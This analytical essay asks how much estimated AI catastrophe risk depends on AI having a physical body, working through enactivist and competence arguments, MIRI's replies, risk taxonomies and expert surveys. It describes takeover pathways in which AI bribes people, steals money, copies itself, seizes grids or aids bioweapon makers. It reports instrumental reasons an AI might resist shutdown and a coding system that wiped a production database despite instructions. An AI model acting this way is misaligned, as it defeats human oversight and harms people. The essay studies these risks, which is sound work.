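# How much estimated AI catastrophe risk rests on autonomous physical takeover

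## What the estimates measure and what the embodiment objection denies

Estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are the probabilities that researchers, forecasters and survey respondents give for AI causing very large-scale harm, up to human extinction. They are usually quoted as a single number, such as 5% or 50%, which covers several quite different scenarios. AI systems might seize control from people. A group might use AI to make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Machine-written propaganda might wreck a political system, states might slide into a war, or institutions might hand so many decisions to software that they slowly stop working.

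The embodiment objection is the claim that people overstate the risk of AI catastrophe because AI has no body. Critics argue that without a living or robotic body, a system lacks the drives, the understanding or the physical reach to take over. How far the objection should lower an estimate depends on which scenarios the estimate covers and which of these the critic says AI lacks. A reader who accepts the objection might discount all of a 10% estimate if it covers only machines overpowering people by force, but perhaps none of it if it covers only people misusing AI, since those people can act physically themselves.

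Working out what would follow from the embodiment objection requires knowing which causal step it denies, but not whether it is true. People in this debate often leave that step unstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used an ensemble of language models to break the opinions of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, into premises. Opposing guests seldom disagreed about current facts, and mostly disagreed about forecasts and causal premises, meaning beliefs about what leads to what. Across all topics, the models had to infer about a third of the causal premises and two-fifths of the definitions because the speakers never stated them. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and two human coders checked the extracted arguments for only thirty speakers. The finding still fits this case, because the embodiment objection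 is a causal premise, and it can lower the probability only of outcomes that depend on the link it denies.

In an example from the same study, the AI researcher Yann LeCun concluded that the risks of rogue superintelligence, bioweapons and AI-driven persuasion were all overstated, partly because personal AI assistants would filter out persuasion attacks the way a spam filter does. That reason applies to persuasion but hardly at all to bioweapons. Because his conclusion combines several risks, anyone applying it to a 10% estimate would first have to separate his claims about each one.

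### The terms

*Catastrophe* means an event above a stated threshold of harm. Some studies set the threshold at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, others at the death of a tenth of humanity, and others at extinction, so two people who both answer "10%" may be estimating very different things. *Existential catastrophe* means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have no further say in what happens to them. Nobody has to die for that to happen, so it does not obviously require machines that can kill.

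A *pathway* is a causal route from AI to catastrophe. *Takeover* is the pathway in which AI systems gain, by any means, control that humans cannot take back. For example, a system with enough money, passwords and compliant officials could take over without moving an object itself. *Autonomous physical takeover* is the narrower case in which machines carry out the decisive steps in the physical world, on AI's own initiative. The embodiment objection applies most clearly to this narrower case, but it is easy to mistakenly extend it to takeover in general.

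*Loss of control* is broader than takeover. It means that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and it can be partial or reversible. For example, a bank that cannot halt its trading program until the exchange closes has temporarily lost control of it without a takeover.

*Misuse* means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. *Structural risk* is harm that comes from competition, dependence or concentrated power, without any single system or person intending it. Cyberattack, persuasion and war don't fit neatly into these categories because they are methods or results that could have different causes. For example, a cyberattack is misuse if a criminal orders it, but may be a step towards takeover if an AI system launches it for its own ends. The embodiment objection applies differently to these two cases, so anyone adjusting an estimate that has a single figure for "cyberattack"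 must first split that figure in two.

### Conditional and unconditional estimates

An *unconditional* estimate is the probability that the catastrophe happens, usually by some date. A *conditional* estimate is the probability that it happens if some assumption holds, and it depends on which assumption is chosen.

Some researchers ask which pathway was responsible, assuming AI has caused a catastrophe. As long as the pathways do not overlap, the answers add up to 100% however likely the catastrophe is. They show only each pathway's share of the risk, so someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand could give the same answers as someone who puts it at one in two. If someone accepts the embodiment objection and removes takeover, the remaining shares are scaled up to total 100% again. The share assigned to misuse then rises even though the estimated chance of a catastrophe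 from misuse has not changed.

Other estimates give the probability of catastrophe on the condition that someone builds AI that can do everything people can do. The embodiment objection may be about whether that condition will ever be met. Someone who thinks that software without a body can never reach human competence expects that it won't be. This belief affects only an unconditional estimate, so it doesn't show that the conditional one is too high.

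The arithmetic needs two more terms. The *share* of a pathway is the fraction of the total estimate that belongs to it. Its *blocked fraction* is the part of its probability that the objection, if true, would remove. Write T for the unconditional total, s for each share and b for each blocked fraction. The total then falls by

T × (s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₙbₙ).

In an invented example, the total catastrophe risk is 10% and takeover accounts for 40% of it. If the embodiment objection rules out all of the takeover risk and affects nothing else, the total drops to 6%. If it rules out only a quarter of the takeover risk, because the other three-quarters involves AI acting through computer networks and hired people, the total drops to 9%. The reduction is four times larger in the first case, even though the reader is equally confident in the objection in both.

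This formula does not account for overlap between pathways. Suppose takeover has a 4% chance and everything else together has an independent 6.25% chance. The total is 1 − 0.96 × 0.9375, which is 10%. Removing takeover leaves 6.25%, slightly more than the 6% that simple subtraction gives, because in a few of the cases where takeover would have caused a catastrophe, something else causes one anyway. The difference is much larger for someone who puts takeover at 40% and everything else at 50%. Their total is 70%, and removing takeover leaves 50%, whereas subtraction gives 30%.

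### The motive form: nothing to want

The motive form of the objection concerns what it takes to want anything. It draws on enactivism, a school in philosophy and cognitive science that traces the mind to a living body's effort to keep itself going. Evan Thompson, one of its main proponents, argues for a deep continuity between life and mind. On this view, an organism's component processes must constantly rebuild one another or it falls apart, and this precariousness gives it something to care about. Ezequiel Di Paolo added the idea of adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate its dealings with its surroundings to avoid conditions that would destroy it.

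Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned autonomy in this self-sustaining sense, together with adaptivity, into design principles for artificial agents. A system with both would have its own point of view, because some things would be good or bad for it, while a system with neither has no concerns, however well it performs. The principles specify what a machine would need to have a stake in the world, and some enactivists allow that such a machine would not have to be biologically alive. The enactive case is therefore stronger against present designs than as a claim about every possible one.

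*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger 2023) applies the argument directly to AI risk. Jaeger, who works in philosophy at the University of Vienna, draws on theoretical biology and argues roughly as follows. A living cell manufactures itself, because its metabolism makes the proteins and membranes that keep the metabolism running. The cell's primary goal, to go on existing, arises from that organisation, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from outside because people supply its instructions, objective and data. An algorithm spends no energy on persisting, and its owner can store, erase and reload it without affecting how it performs. Jaeger concludes that a system with no drive to preserve itself has no agency of its own, and therefore no general intelligence.

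Jaeger argues that a robot body would not change any of this. Designers keep a computer's software and hardware as separate as they can, whereas in a cell the two continually produce each other. Sensors and motors are just more equipment that an engineer supplies. Jaeger concludes that an unaligned, autonomous general AI running free is extremely unlikely, and that overcoming the obstacles would take a new kind of computing architecture and far more flexible materials than anyone has. He thinks artificial general intelligence, if it ever comes, will come from a biology laboratory. His argument therefore does not support the popular version of the objection, which holds that AI is harmless until it gets robots.

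The best short reply predates his paper. It appears in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. A system will achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running than if someone turns it off. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to prevent its own shutdown as a means to its goal, even if a programmer supplied that goal and nobody gave the system a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and other things that are useful whatever the goal.

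The reply is an argument about planning, with no experiment behind it, and it assumes a system that compares outcomes and picks actions accordingly. But Jaeger concedes much of that. He allows that algorithms can have purposes, choose among tasks without direct human intervention and contain models of the physical world, but he denies that the purposes are their own. The remaining disagreement is over whether the danger depends on who owns the goal or on how effectively the system pursues it, and ownership seems to make little difference to bystanders. The motive form would remove takeover from a risk estimate only if no AI system would pursue even a borrowed goal against the wishes of the people who run it, which Jaeger's premises don't establish.

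One can also doubt AI motives without appealing to embodiment. *Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) argues that AI need not be an agent. A machine that answers questions has no goal beyond the right answer, and a developer who worries about harmful drives can leave autonomy out of the design. Özkural accepts that people could program motivations that turned out to be harmful. His argument lowers the risk only to the extent that developers choose the safer designs, whereas Jaeger's, if sound, would hold whatever they chose.

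### The competence form: nothing to understand with

According to the competence form of the embodiment objection, even if an AI system had goals, it could not understand the world well enough to be dangerous in the way people fear. Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the most careful statement of this view in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The paper lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, the fourth of which is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain.

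Her evidence comes from several fields. Neuroscientists find that the brain structures behind cognition are closely linked to those that control sensing and movement. Psychologists and linguists find that people ground many, perhaps all, abstract concepts in physical experience, as the bodily metaphors of everyday speech suggest. Emotions and social biases, which engineers tend to regard as noise, appear to help human thinking work. Mitchell infers from this that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, in which the capacity to reason may not be separable from desires, a sense of self and common sense.

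Mitchell uses this to criticize two well-known scenarios. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, and imagines a superintelligent system that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines a climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of the human population. She objects that both scenarios require a machine that is brilliant at planning but lacks ordinary common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests such a combination is possible.

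Mitchell writes only that it is "not at all clear" that the attributes can be separated. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarizes one of her talks and describes the body as mattering to "(at least) our form of intelligence", which allows for other forms that may not need one. All the evidence is about human beings. It makes a disembodied copy of a human mind look doubtful, but leaves open whether another kind of mind could do the dangerous things by other means. Mitchell also differs from Jaeger over robots. She complains that existing robots and autonomous vehicles get only limited feedback from the world, and points to research in embodied AI and developmental robotics as a neglected approach. If she is right, better robots could weaken the objection over time.

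François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a related case in his essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which an AI system improves itself faster and faster. In the essay's summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that intelligence is situational. He describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture, and says the environment is the current bottleneck. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018), an outlet critical of strong claims for AI, quotes, he adds that the brain has built-in assumptions about having hands that grab and eyes that move, and that human intelligence needs these to start controlling a body.

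Chollet disputes how fast AI could improve. If he is right, a sudden leap to overwhelming capability is unlikely, and so are the takeover scenarios that depend on one. A slow takeover, or an attack by a terrorist with a capable AI assistant, does not require such a leap. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) points out that Go-playing programs had recently improved very fast without anything like self-improvement, so rapid gains need not come from the recursive self-improvement that Chollet attacks. MIRI had also noted earlier that year that an AI system could start from all of humanity's accumulated knowledge. If much of human intelligence is stored outside the brain, a good deal of it is in writing, which software can access.

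Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith take the competence form of the objection furthest in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue in part that human-like performance would need human-like complexity. A reader commenting on a review of the book at Astral Codex Ten was inclined to grant this, but asked what law of physics would keep machines from becoming that complex. This is only a blog comment, but it is a fair question for anyone who claims that machines will never reach human-like performance.

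*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* offers a more general reply, rejecting the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. If AI has an unfamiliar profile of strengths and weaknesses, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and those failures do not by themselves show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. Likewise, a brilliant result on one kind of task does not guarantee breadth. Mitchell herself stresses that things people find easy, such as walking down a crowded pavement, are hard for machines, while mathematics and board games are comparatively easy for them.

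The premise that "AI lacks understanding" is too coarse for risk estimates. Finding a flaw in a program and calming a frightened crowd take very different skills, and only the second looks much like what Mitchell says is hard for machines. Anyone making the competence form of the objection has to name a skill and show that a given pathway requires it. This form is also the most vulnerable to new developments in AI. Mitchell wrote in mid-2021 about the systems of that time, and whenever a system without a body displays a skill that was supposed to require one, the objection no longer applies to the pathways that depend on that skill.

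### The physical-action form: nobody to do the work

The physical-action form has the simplest premise, that software has no hands. Its best-known advocate is the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and published on Idle Words. Cegłowski asks how Stephen Hawking, despite his enormous advantage in intelligence, would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour all day and it would still stay out. Cegłowski argues that an AI system on a server would at first be in the same position, with no means of physical action, and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants".

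Cegłowski uses two more animal examples to argue that even an AI system with a body or an army might not get its way. Albert Einstein, whom he describes as burly, could try force on the cat, but force has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might put up a good fight. In the 1930s, Australian troops with machine guns tried to cull emus and failed.

MIRI replies that an internet connection is enough in a modern economy. An AI without a body can trade shares, open an email account, hire freelancers or permanent staff, telephone people, rent computing power and copy its own code to another machine. It can pay somebody through an errand service to get a cat into a carrier. People are also much easier to influence than cats, since they act on abstract ideas and reasoning and respond to written offers or threats. MIRI observes of the emus that repeated encounters favour the more adaptable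 side, as when humans went from fighting rats with clubs to using poison and birth control.

Both sides argue mostly by analogy, and I would not put much weight on the cats. The list of online services is stronger evidence, because each item was an ordinary transaction in 2017. Cegłowski's own sentence also concedes the decisive point, because lacking hands is only an inconvenience for an AI system that can get what it wants by talking to people. His further doubt, that a very alien intelligence might be unable to model human beings, concerns the system's competence rather than its lack of a body.

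The physical-action form of the objection still applies only to steps for which an AI system can find neither a willing, deceived or coerced person nor an existing machine it can operate. Scenario studies have tried to identify these steps.

### Which pathways each form would reach

Suppose each form were true in a version strong enough to matter. It would touch the pathways as follows.

| Pathway | Motive form | Competence form | Physical-action form |
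|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous physical takeover | Blocks it | Blocks it if the machines lack a skill they need | Blocks it if the decisive steps need machines that do not yet exist |
| Takeover through networks, money and people | Blocks it | Blocks it if the missing skill is long-range planning or understanding people | Blocks only steps that nobody can be paid, tricked or forced into doing |
| Cyberattack on AI's own initiative | Blocks it | Blocks it only if the missing skill is one that hacking needs | Leaves it almost whole |
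| Mass persuasion on AI's own initiative | Blocks it | Blocks it if persuading people takes bodily experience | Leaves it |
| Misuse by people | Leaves it | Blocks the part that depends on AI supplying the missing skill | Leaves it, since people supply the hands |
| War | Leaves it, unless AI's own aims start the war | Leaves most of it, and may raise the risk of error | Leaves it, since the weapons already exist |
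| Structural failure | Leaves it | Leaves most of it, and may make it worse | Leaves it |

The motive column divides the pathways most cleanly. It removes every pathway that needs an AI system with aims of its own, including those that run entirely through computers, and keeps every pathway in which people supply the aims. The critics draw the line in much the same place. Jaeger locates the danger in deceptive applications of narrow AI and calls regulation urgent. The Idle Words talk ends with surveillance, people exploiting other people, and the way machine learning shifts power. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) take the opposite side in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey that sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of mistake they think each contains, but they too point out that an entirely benign system is a disaster in the wrong hands.

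In the competence column, the blocked fraction depends on the skill in question. This is the only form of the objection that affects the misuse estimate. For example, if AI cannot master the practical side of laboratory work, it cannot teach it to a would-be poisoner, and the misuse estimate falls too, by an amount that depends on how much the attacker already knew.

The same premise can also raise the estimated risk. Mitchell describes how systems that lack common sense fail unpredictably when circumstances differ from their training data, and an institution that relies on such systems is exposed to those failures. Özkural makes a similar point about factories, where heavy industrial robots have already killed people and a more intelligent machine might have avoided the accident. He adds that robotic weapons need only rudimentary intelligence, so the competence form blocks little of the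 risk from war. Someone who accepts this form should therefore be ready to enter a negative blocked fraction for some pathways.

The physical-action column is nearly empty, although "it has no body" is probably the first version of the objection that comes to mind. That version removes a large part of an estimate only if whoever made it was thinking mainly of robots, and a headline figure doesn't show whether they were.

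Readers who accept more than one form of the objection cannot add the columns together. If the motive form has already removed takeover risk, the physical-action form cannot reduce that risk further. Combining forms lowers the estimate further only where they affect different pathways. The clearest case is the motive and competence forms, which together could remove takeover risk and some misuse risk but would leave the risks from war and structural failure nearly unchanged.

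## How risk taxonomies divide the pathways

Researchers, governments and companies have published dozens of taxonomies of AI risk. Most sort harms by who or what causes them, whether anyone intended them, or which part of life they damage. None of the general taxonomies below sorts harms by whether AI would need a body to cause them, so a reader has to check each category to find out how much of a taxonomy the embodiment objection affects.

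### Physical effects and a physical body

A *physical effect* is a change in the world outside computers, such as a death, a blackout or a wrecked machine. A *robot body* is an AI-controlled machine that can move about or handle things, such as a drone, a driverless car or a humanoid robot. Many harms involve physical effects but no robot body.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes two attacks from before modern AI in which people or existing equipment did the physical work. In 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet reportedly damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant badly enough to put them out of service. It attacked industrial control systems, so the plant's own equipment did the damage. In the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others, a person with access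 to a sophisticated laboratory grew and dried the spores, and the post delivered them. The physical work would have been the same if an AI system had written the worm or advised the anthrax attacker.

The boundary is blurred in places. A software-controlled power grid is a sort of body, since a program can sense and act through it. But counting the grid as a body would not support the embodiment objection, because an AI would then have a body as soon as a utility connected the AI to the controls.

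### Taxonomies that sort by cause

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) divide catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Autonomous physical takeover could fall only under rogue AIs, because people cause the harm in the other three categories through their aims, rivalry or carelessness. An AI race might lead to armies full of robotic weapons, but only because governments chose to buy them. The rogue AI category also includes systems that act entirely through networks and hired people, without using robots.

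The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It treats loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control as systemic risks. Of these four, only loss of control could include a takeover by robots.

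*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two documents define loss of control differently. In the EU Code, it means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the 2025 Safety Report, it means that AI systems are outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The paper, from Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, compares the definitions using a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after people had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the EU definition covers this incident, but the Safety Report's does not. Neither definition mentions machines in the physical world, so losing control of a model with no robot attached can meet both.

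Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) sort risks by who is accountable. Their six types are diffusion of responsibility, harm bigger than expected, harm worse than expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. Takeover has no category of its own, although some of their stories come close to it. In one, a "production web" of automated companies keeps running against human interests, and humanity has to decide when and how to stop it physically. At best, shutting it down causes decades of economic dislocation, and at worst humanity perishes before it can organise a defence. Such a network might well operate many machines, but no AI system would have had to seize them because companies would have installed them for profit.

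Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds as smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience, until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Autonomous physical takeover would be decisive, whereas an accumulative catastrophe would not require robots. The distinction does not show how much of the decisive risk depends on robots.

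### The MIT repository

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of such schemes. It extracts 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks and classifies them by subject, in seven domains and 24 subdomains, and by cause.

The classification by cause has three parts. *Entity* records whether the harm results from a decision or action by a person or by an AI system. *Intent* records whether the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. *Timing* records whether it happens before or after deployment. For example, a lending program that unexpectedly rejects applicants because of their race would count as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware would count as human, intentional and post-deployment. *The AI risk repository* coded 1,480 of the risks, or 86%, in this way. Most of the remaining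 entries contained too little information or did not describe a risk.

When the repository launched in August 2024, the coders attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. They placed 65% of the risks after deployment and 10% before it. These percentages describe only the launch version. The repository held about 770 risk categories then, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and has since more than doubled.

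The AI code covers any harm that follows from an AI system's decision or action, including the lending program's mistakes. The 51% therefore includes more than the risks that come from AI acting for itself, which are the ones the motive form of the objection would remove. The percentages also measure how often authors list a kind of risk, which is weak evidence of how likely it is. The coding doesn't record whether the AI system had a body, so the embodiment objection cannot be applied to the figures directly.

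### From hazard to harm

Chin describes six risks along seven dimensions and traces how each risk would unfold, from a hazard to an event that releases it to a consequence. Three dimensions matter most for the embodiment objection: whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from AI's competence or its failure, and whether humans or AI systems act. The others are whether one agent or many are involved, whether causes combine linearly or feed back on each other, whether the harm spills over to outsiders, and whether it is direct or indirect.

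For CBRN weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin lists humans as the acting entity because the attacker carries out the steps, though AI makes some of them easier. A cyberattack can follow a similar path from a capable model to damaged infrastructure, but Chin notes that it can take place entirely on computers and, in theory, without human involvement. The environmental risk doesn't depend on AI's abilities, because its hazard is the energy that data centres use. In the geopolitical case, a race to develop AI raises tension between states until a trigger starts a war.

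Chin's path for gradual loss of control begins with AI systems that do useful work and displace people from their jobs. Eventually people can no longer afford what they need to live, and they lose their autonomy. Chin writes that the competence involved can vary, but the summary table lists this risk as one of competent AI. If poorly performing systems could also cause this risk, the competence form of the objection would rule out far less of it.

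Only the path for sudden loss of control includes robots directed by AI itself. In that path, a superintelligent system creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. Chin takes this sequence from a work of fiction and observes that people who argue for sudden takeover usually don't spell out the physical steps. They argue that a superintelligent system would seek power whatever its goal, and they treat disaster as the default result. Critics who raise the physical-action form of the objection can point to the missing steps. But because those steps are missing, a probability based on such an argument has no specific share for robots that critics could subtract.

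Chin's historical parallel for sudden takeover is the 1973 coup in Chile, when the military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Chin finds it conceivable that a sufficiently autonomous AI system could orchestrate something similar by coordinating people remotely. Soldiers would then supply the force, so this scenario would not involve new machines either. This is speculation, and the paper gives no probability for it or for any of its pathways, each of which follows only one scenario.

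### Twelve scenarios for loss of control

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to put a price on. They call eight of these *bounded*, meaning that people could contain the damage, perhaps at great cost. The other four, which they call *strict*, end in human extinction. None of the 12 falls into a lower category, *deviation*, which covers incidents that cost less than about 1.4 billion dollars, such as the wiped database.

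A graph plots the 12 scenarios by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Both axes use the same dollar estimate, so the graph ranks the scenarios by cost alone. The estimates run from about 3 billion dollars for a system that hacks into banks to about 544 trillion for extinction, with a war between the United States and China at 5.5 trillion. Some estimates depend on rough assumptions. For example, the figure of 120 trillion dollars for a pandemic that kills "a significant number of people" is based on roughly a quarter to a third of humanity dying, with each life valued at 50,000 dollars.

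The outcomes themselves are more useful here than their prices. In the passages that Stix and colleagues quote, only two of the 12 mention drones:

- In a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones then kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers.
- In a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, a military AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones that jam signals. China responds, and AI-directed systems on both sides escalate the conflict.

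In the first scenario, the drones matter only if the threshold for catastrophe is extinction, because the weapons have already passed the lower threshold of killing a tenth of humanity. The quoted passage leaves open whether people or machines put the weapons in place, and the physical-action form of the objection would apply to that step much more than to the drones. In the second scenario, the drones do act on an AI's decision, but the armed forces supplied them, and the outcome is an accidental war.

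In most of the other scenarios, AI acts through people or existing systems instead of a body of its own. One system steals billions of dollars and bribes people to approve its changes to computer code. Another contacts terrorist groups and helps them make biological weapons. Two take over power grids or other infrastructure that people have already connected to them, and one uses an email assistant to gradually make people distrust each other. Some of the passages about extinction don't specify a method.

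Two of the 12 scenarios involve drones, but that share is not a probability estimate. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, and dropped scenarios whose outcomes they could not quantify. A quiet takeover through institutions is hard to quantify and also depends least on robots. The selection may therefore make loss of control look more dependent on physical violence than it does in the wider literature.

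### Risks that do come from robots

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 risks from AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world, and groups them as physical, informational, economic and social.

The two physical risks are deliberate harm and accidental harm. People have already designed AI-controlled drones to kill, and researchers have shown that attackers can bypass the safety rules of the language models in commercial robots. An attacker could then make a robot detonate explosives or run into someone. Accidents may result from a badly specified goal, faulty hardware or a poor grasp of the situation. In one example, a swarm of robots gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself.

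The other ten risks come mostly from how people own, use and depend on robots. Informational risks include household robots that record their owners or pass on false information. The economic risks are job losses, inequality and concentration of power, since those who can afford robots could do without other people's labour. The social risks include discrimination, unclear liability, unhealthy attachment and the wider transformation of society, which might include robots enforcing an authoritarian government's orders.

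None of the 12 risks is a takeover by machines. The closest are misaligned behaviour and a possible coup "involving" embodied AI. Perlo and colleagues treat the first as one cause of accidents and discuss the second, which people could lead, under concentration of power. The paper deals mainly with civilian robots, so it leaves out much of what armed ones might do. Still, it shows that risks from robots need not involve a takeover. Most of these risks would remain even if the motive form of the objection were true, because people or accidents cause them. The physical-action form has little bearing on them either, since these systems have bodies.

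### Marking the 24 subdomains

*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, defines its subdomains in enough detail to test the whole taxonomy this way. The table below shows the minimum required for each subdomain's typical harm to occur. "Robot body" would mean that the harm requires a robot controlled by the AI itself. "Physical effects" means that the harm must happen in the physical world, but people or existing equipment can cause it. "Neither" means that information, money or decisions are enough.

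| Subdomain | Least it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | Neither | A biased decision does the harm |
| 1.2 Toxic content | Neither | Words and images do the harm |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Neither | Some groups get worse decisions |
| 2.1 Loss of privacy | Neither | Software leaks or infers personal data |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities | Neither | Attackers steal data or alter outputs |
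| 3.1 False information | Neither | People believe it |
| 3.2 Loss of consensus reality | Neither | People stop sharing a picture of the world |
| 4.1 Disinformation and surveillance | Neither | Both can run on networks |
| 4.2 Fraud and manipulation | Neither | Victims hand over money or change their behaviour |
| 4.3 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Physical effects | People can use the weapons; autonomous weapons are one option |
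| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Neither | Users trust bad advice or become dependent |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency | Neither | People delegate key decisions |
| 6.1 Power centralisation | Neither | Owners of AI gain wealth and influence |
| 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs | Neither | Software can replace office work |
| 6.3 Devaluation of human effort | Neither | Generated work competes with human work |
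| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Neither | Rivals release unsafe systems |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Neither | Rules fall behind |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Physical effects | Data centres use energy and materials |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Neither | AI can seek power by deceiving people and copying itself |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | Physical effects | People or existing equipment can turn them into mass harm |
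| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Neither | A wrong decision is enough |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency | Neither | Nobody can find the error |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | Neither | The possible victim is the AI system |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Neither | Interacting programs can crash a market |

Of the 24 subdomains, none requires a robot body, three require physical effects, and 21 require neither. A reader could reasonably move two of the three, subdomains 4.3 and 7.2, to "neither", because a cyberattack that only empties bank accounts would fit 4.3 and a persuasion campaign would fit 7.2.

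The middle mark also depends on the threshold for catastrophe. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated these subdomains, and large financial losses or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms could count as a catastrophe without any deaths. If only deaths count, every subdomain needs physical effects to become a catastrophe, but none needs a robot, since people can die from a disease, a famine or a war between human armies.

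No subdomain is counted as requiring robot bodies, partly because the count records only the minimum each one needs. Several could involve robots, and autonomous physical takeover would fit most naturally in subdomain 7.1. But 7.1 also covers takeover through networks and hired people, so it does not require robots.

The counts also don't measure shares of risk. Discrimination and toxic content fill three subdomains, while AI pursuing its own goals has one, 7.1. Dividing 7.1 into ten subdomains would raise the count without changing the risk, and someone who expects takeover to cause nearly every catastrophe could assign 90% of the total risk to 7.1 alone.

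The rows also overlap. Suppose a company rushes out an unsafe system to beat a rival, and the system pursues its own goal by helping terrorists make a pathogen. This event belongs under competitive dynamics (6.4), AI pursuing its own goals (7.1), dangerous capabilities (7.2) and weapons (4.3). Anyone who added up the rows' probabilities would count it four times. If they then accepted the motive form of the objection and deleted only row 7.1, they would still count the event three times, even though the objection rules it out.

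## Expert surveys that divide the risk

Most surveys about AI risk ask for a single probability of catastrophe. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent 135 researchers in AI safety and governance the survey that comes closest to dividing the risk by pathway. Seventy-five replied. They were asked to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already occurred, and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause, with a sixth option for anything else.

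Because the question assumes a catastrophe, the answers give shares of the risk but don't measure its size. They do show where researchers disagree about what would cause the damage, and the embodiment objection is relevant to that disagreement.

### Five scenarios and a remainder

The questionnaire described the scenarios roughly like this:

- *Superintelligence*: A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, as in Nick Bostrom's book of that name.
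- *Influence-seeking systems*: Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they eventually take control. This comes from the second part of *What failure looks like*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
- *Easy-to-measure goals*: AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. This comes from the first part of the same essay.
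- *War*: Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans that would not otherwise have ended in catastrophe. People do the damage deliberately, with AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons.
- *Misuse*: One or more actors intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other scenarios". None of the five stood out, not even the sudden takeover by one superintelligent system that most people remember from Bostrom's book.

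The medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, which is possible even though each researcher's answers add up to 100%. The means also add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Suppose three researchers divide the risk among three scenarios, and each gives 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. Every scenario then has a mean of 33% but a median of 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. The medians are lower because they don't reflect how strongly a minority believes in its favourite scenario.

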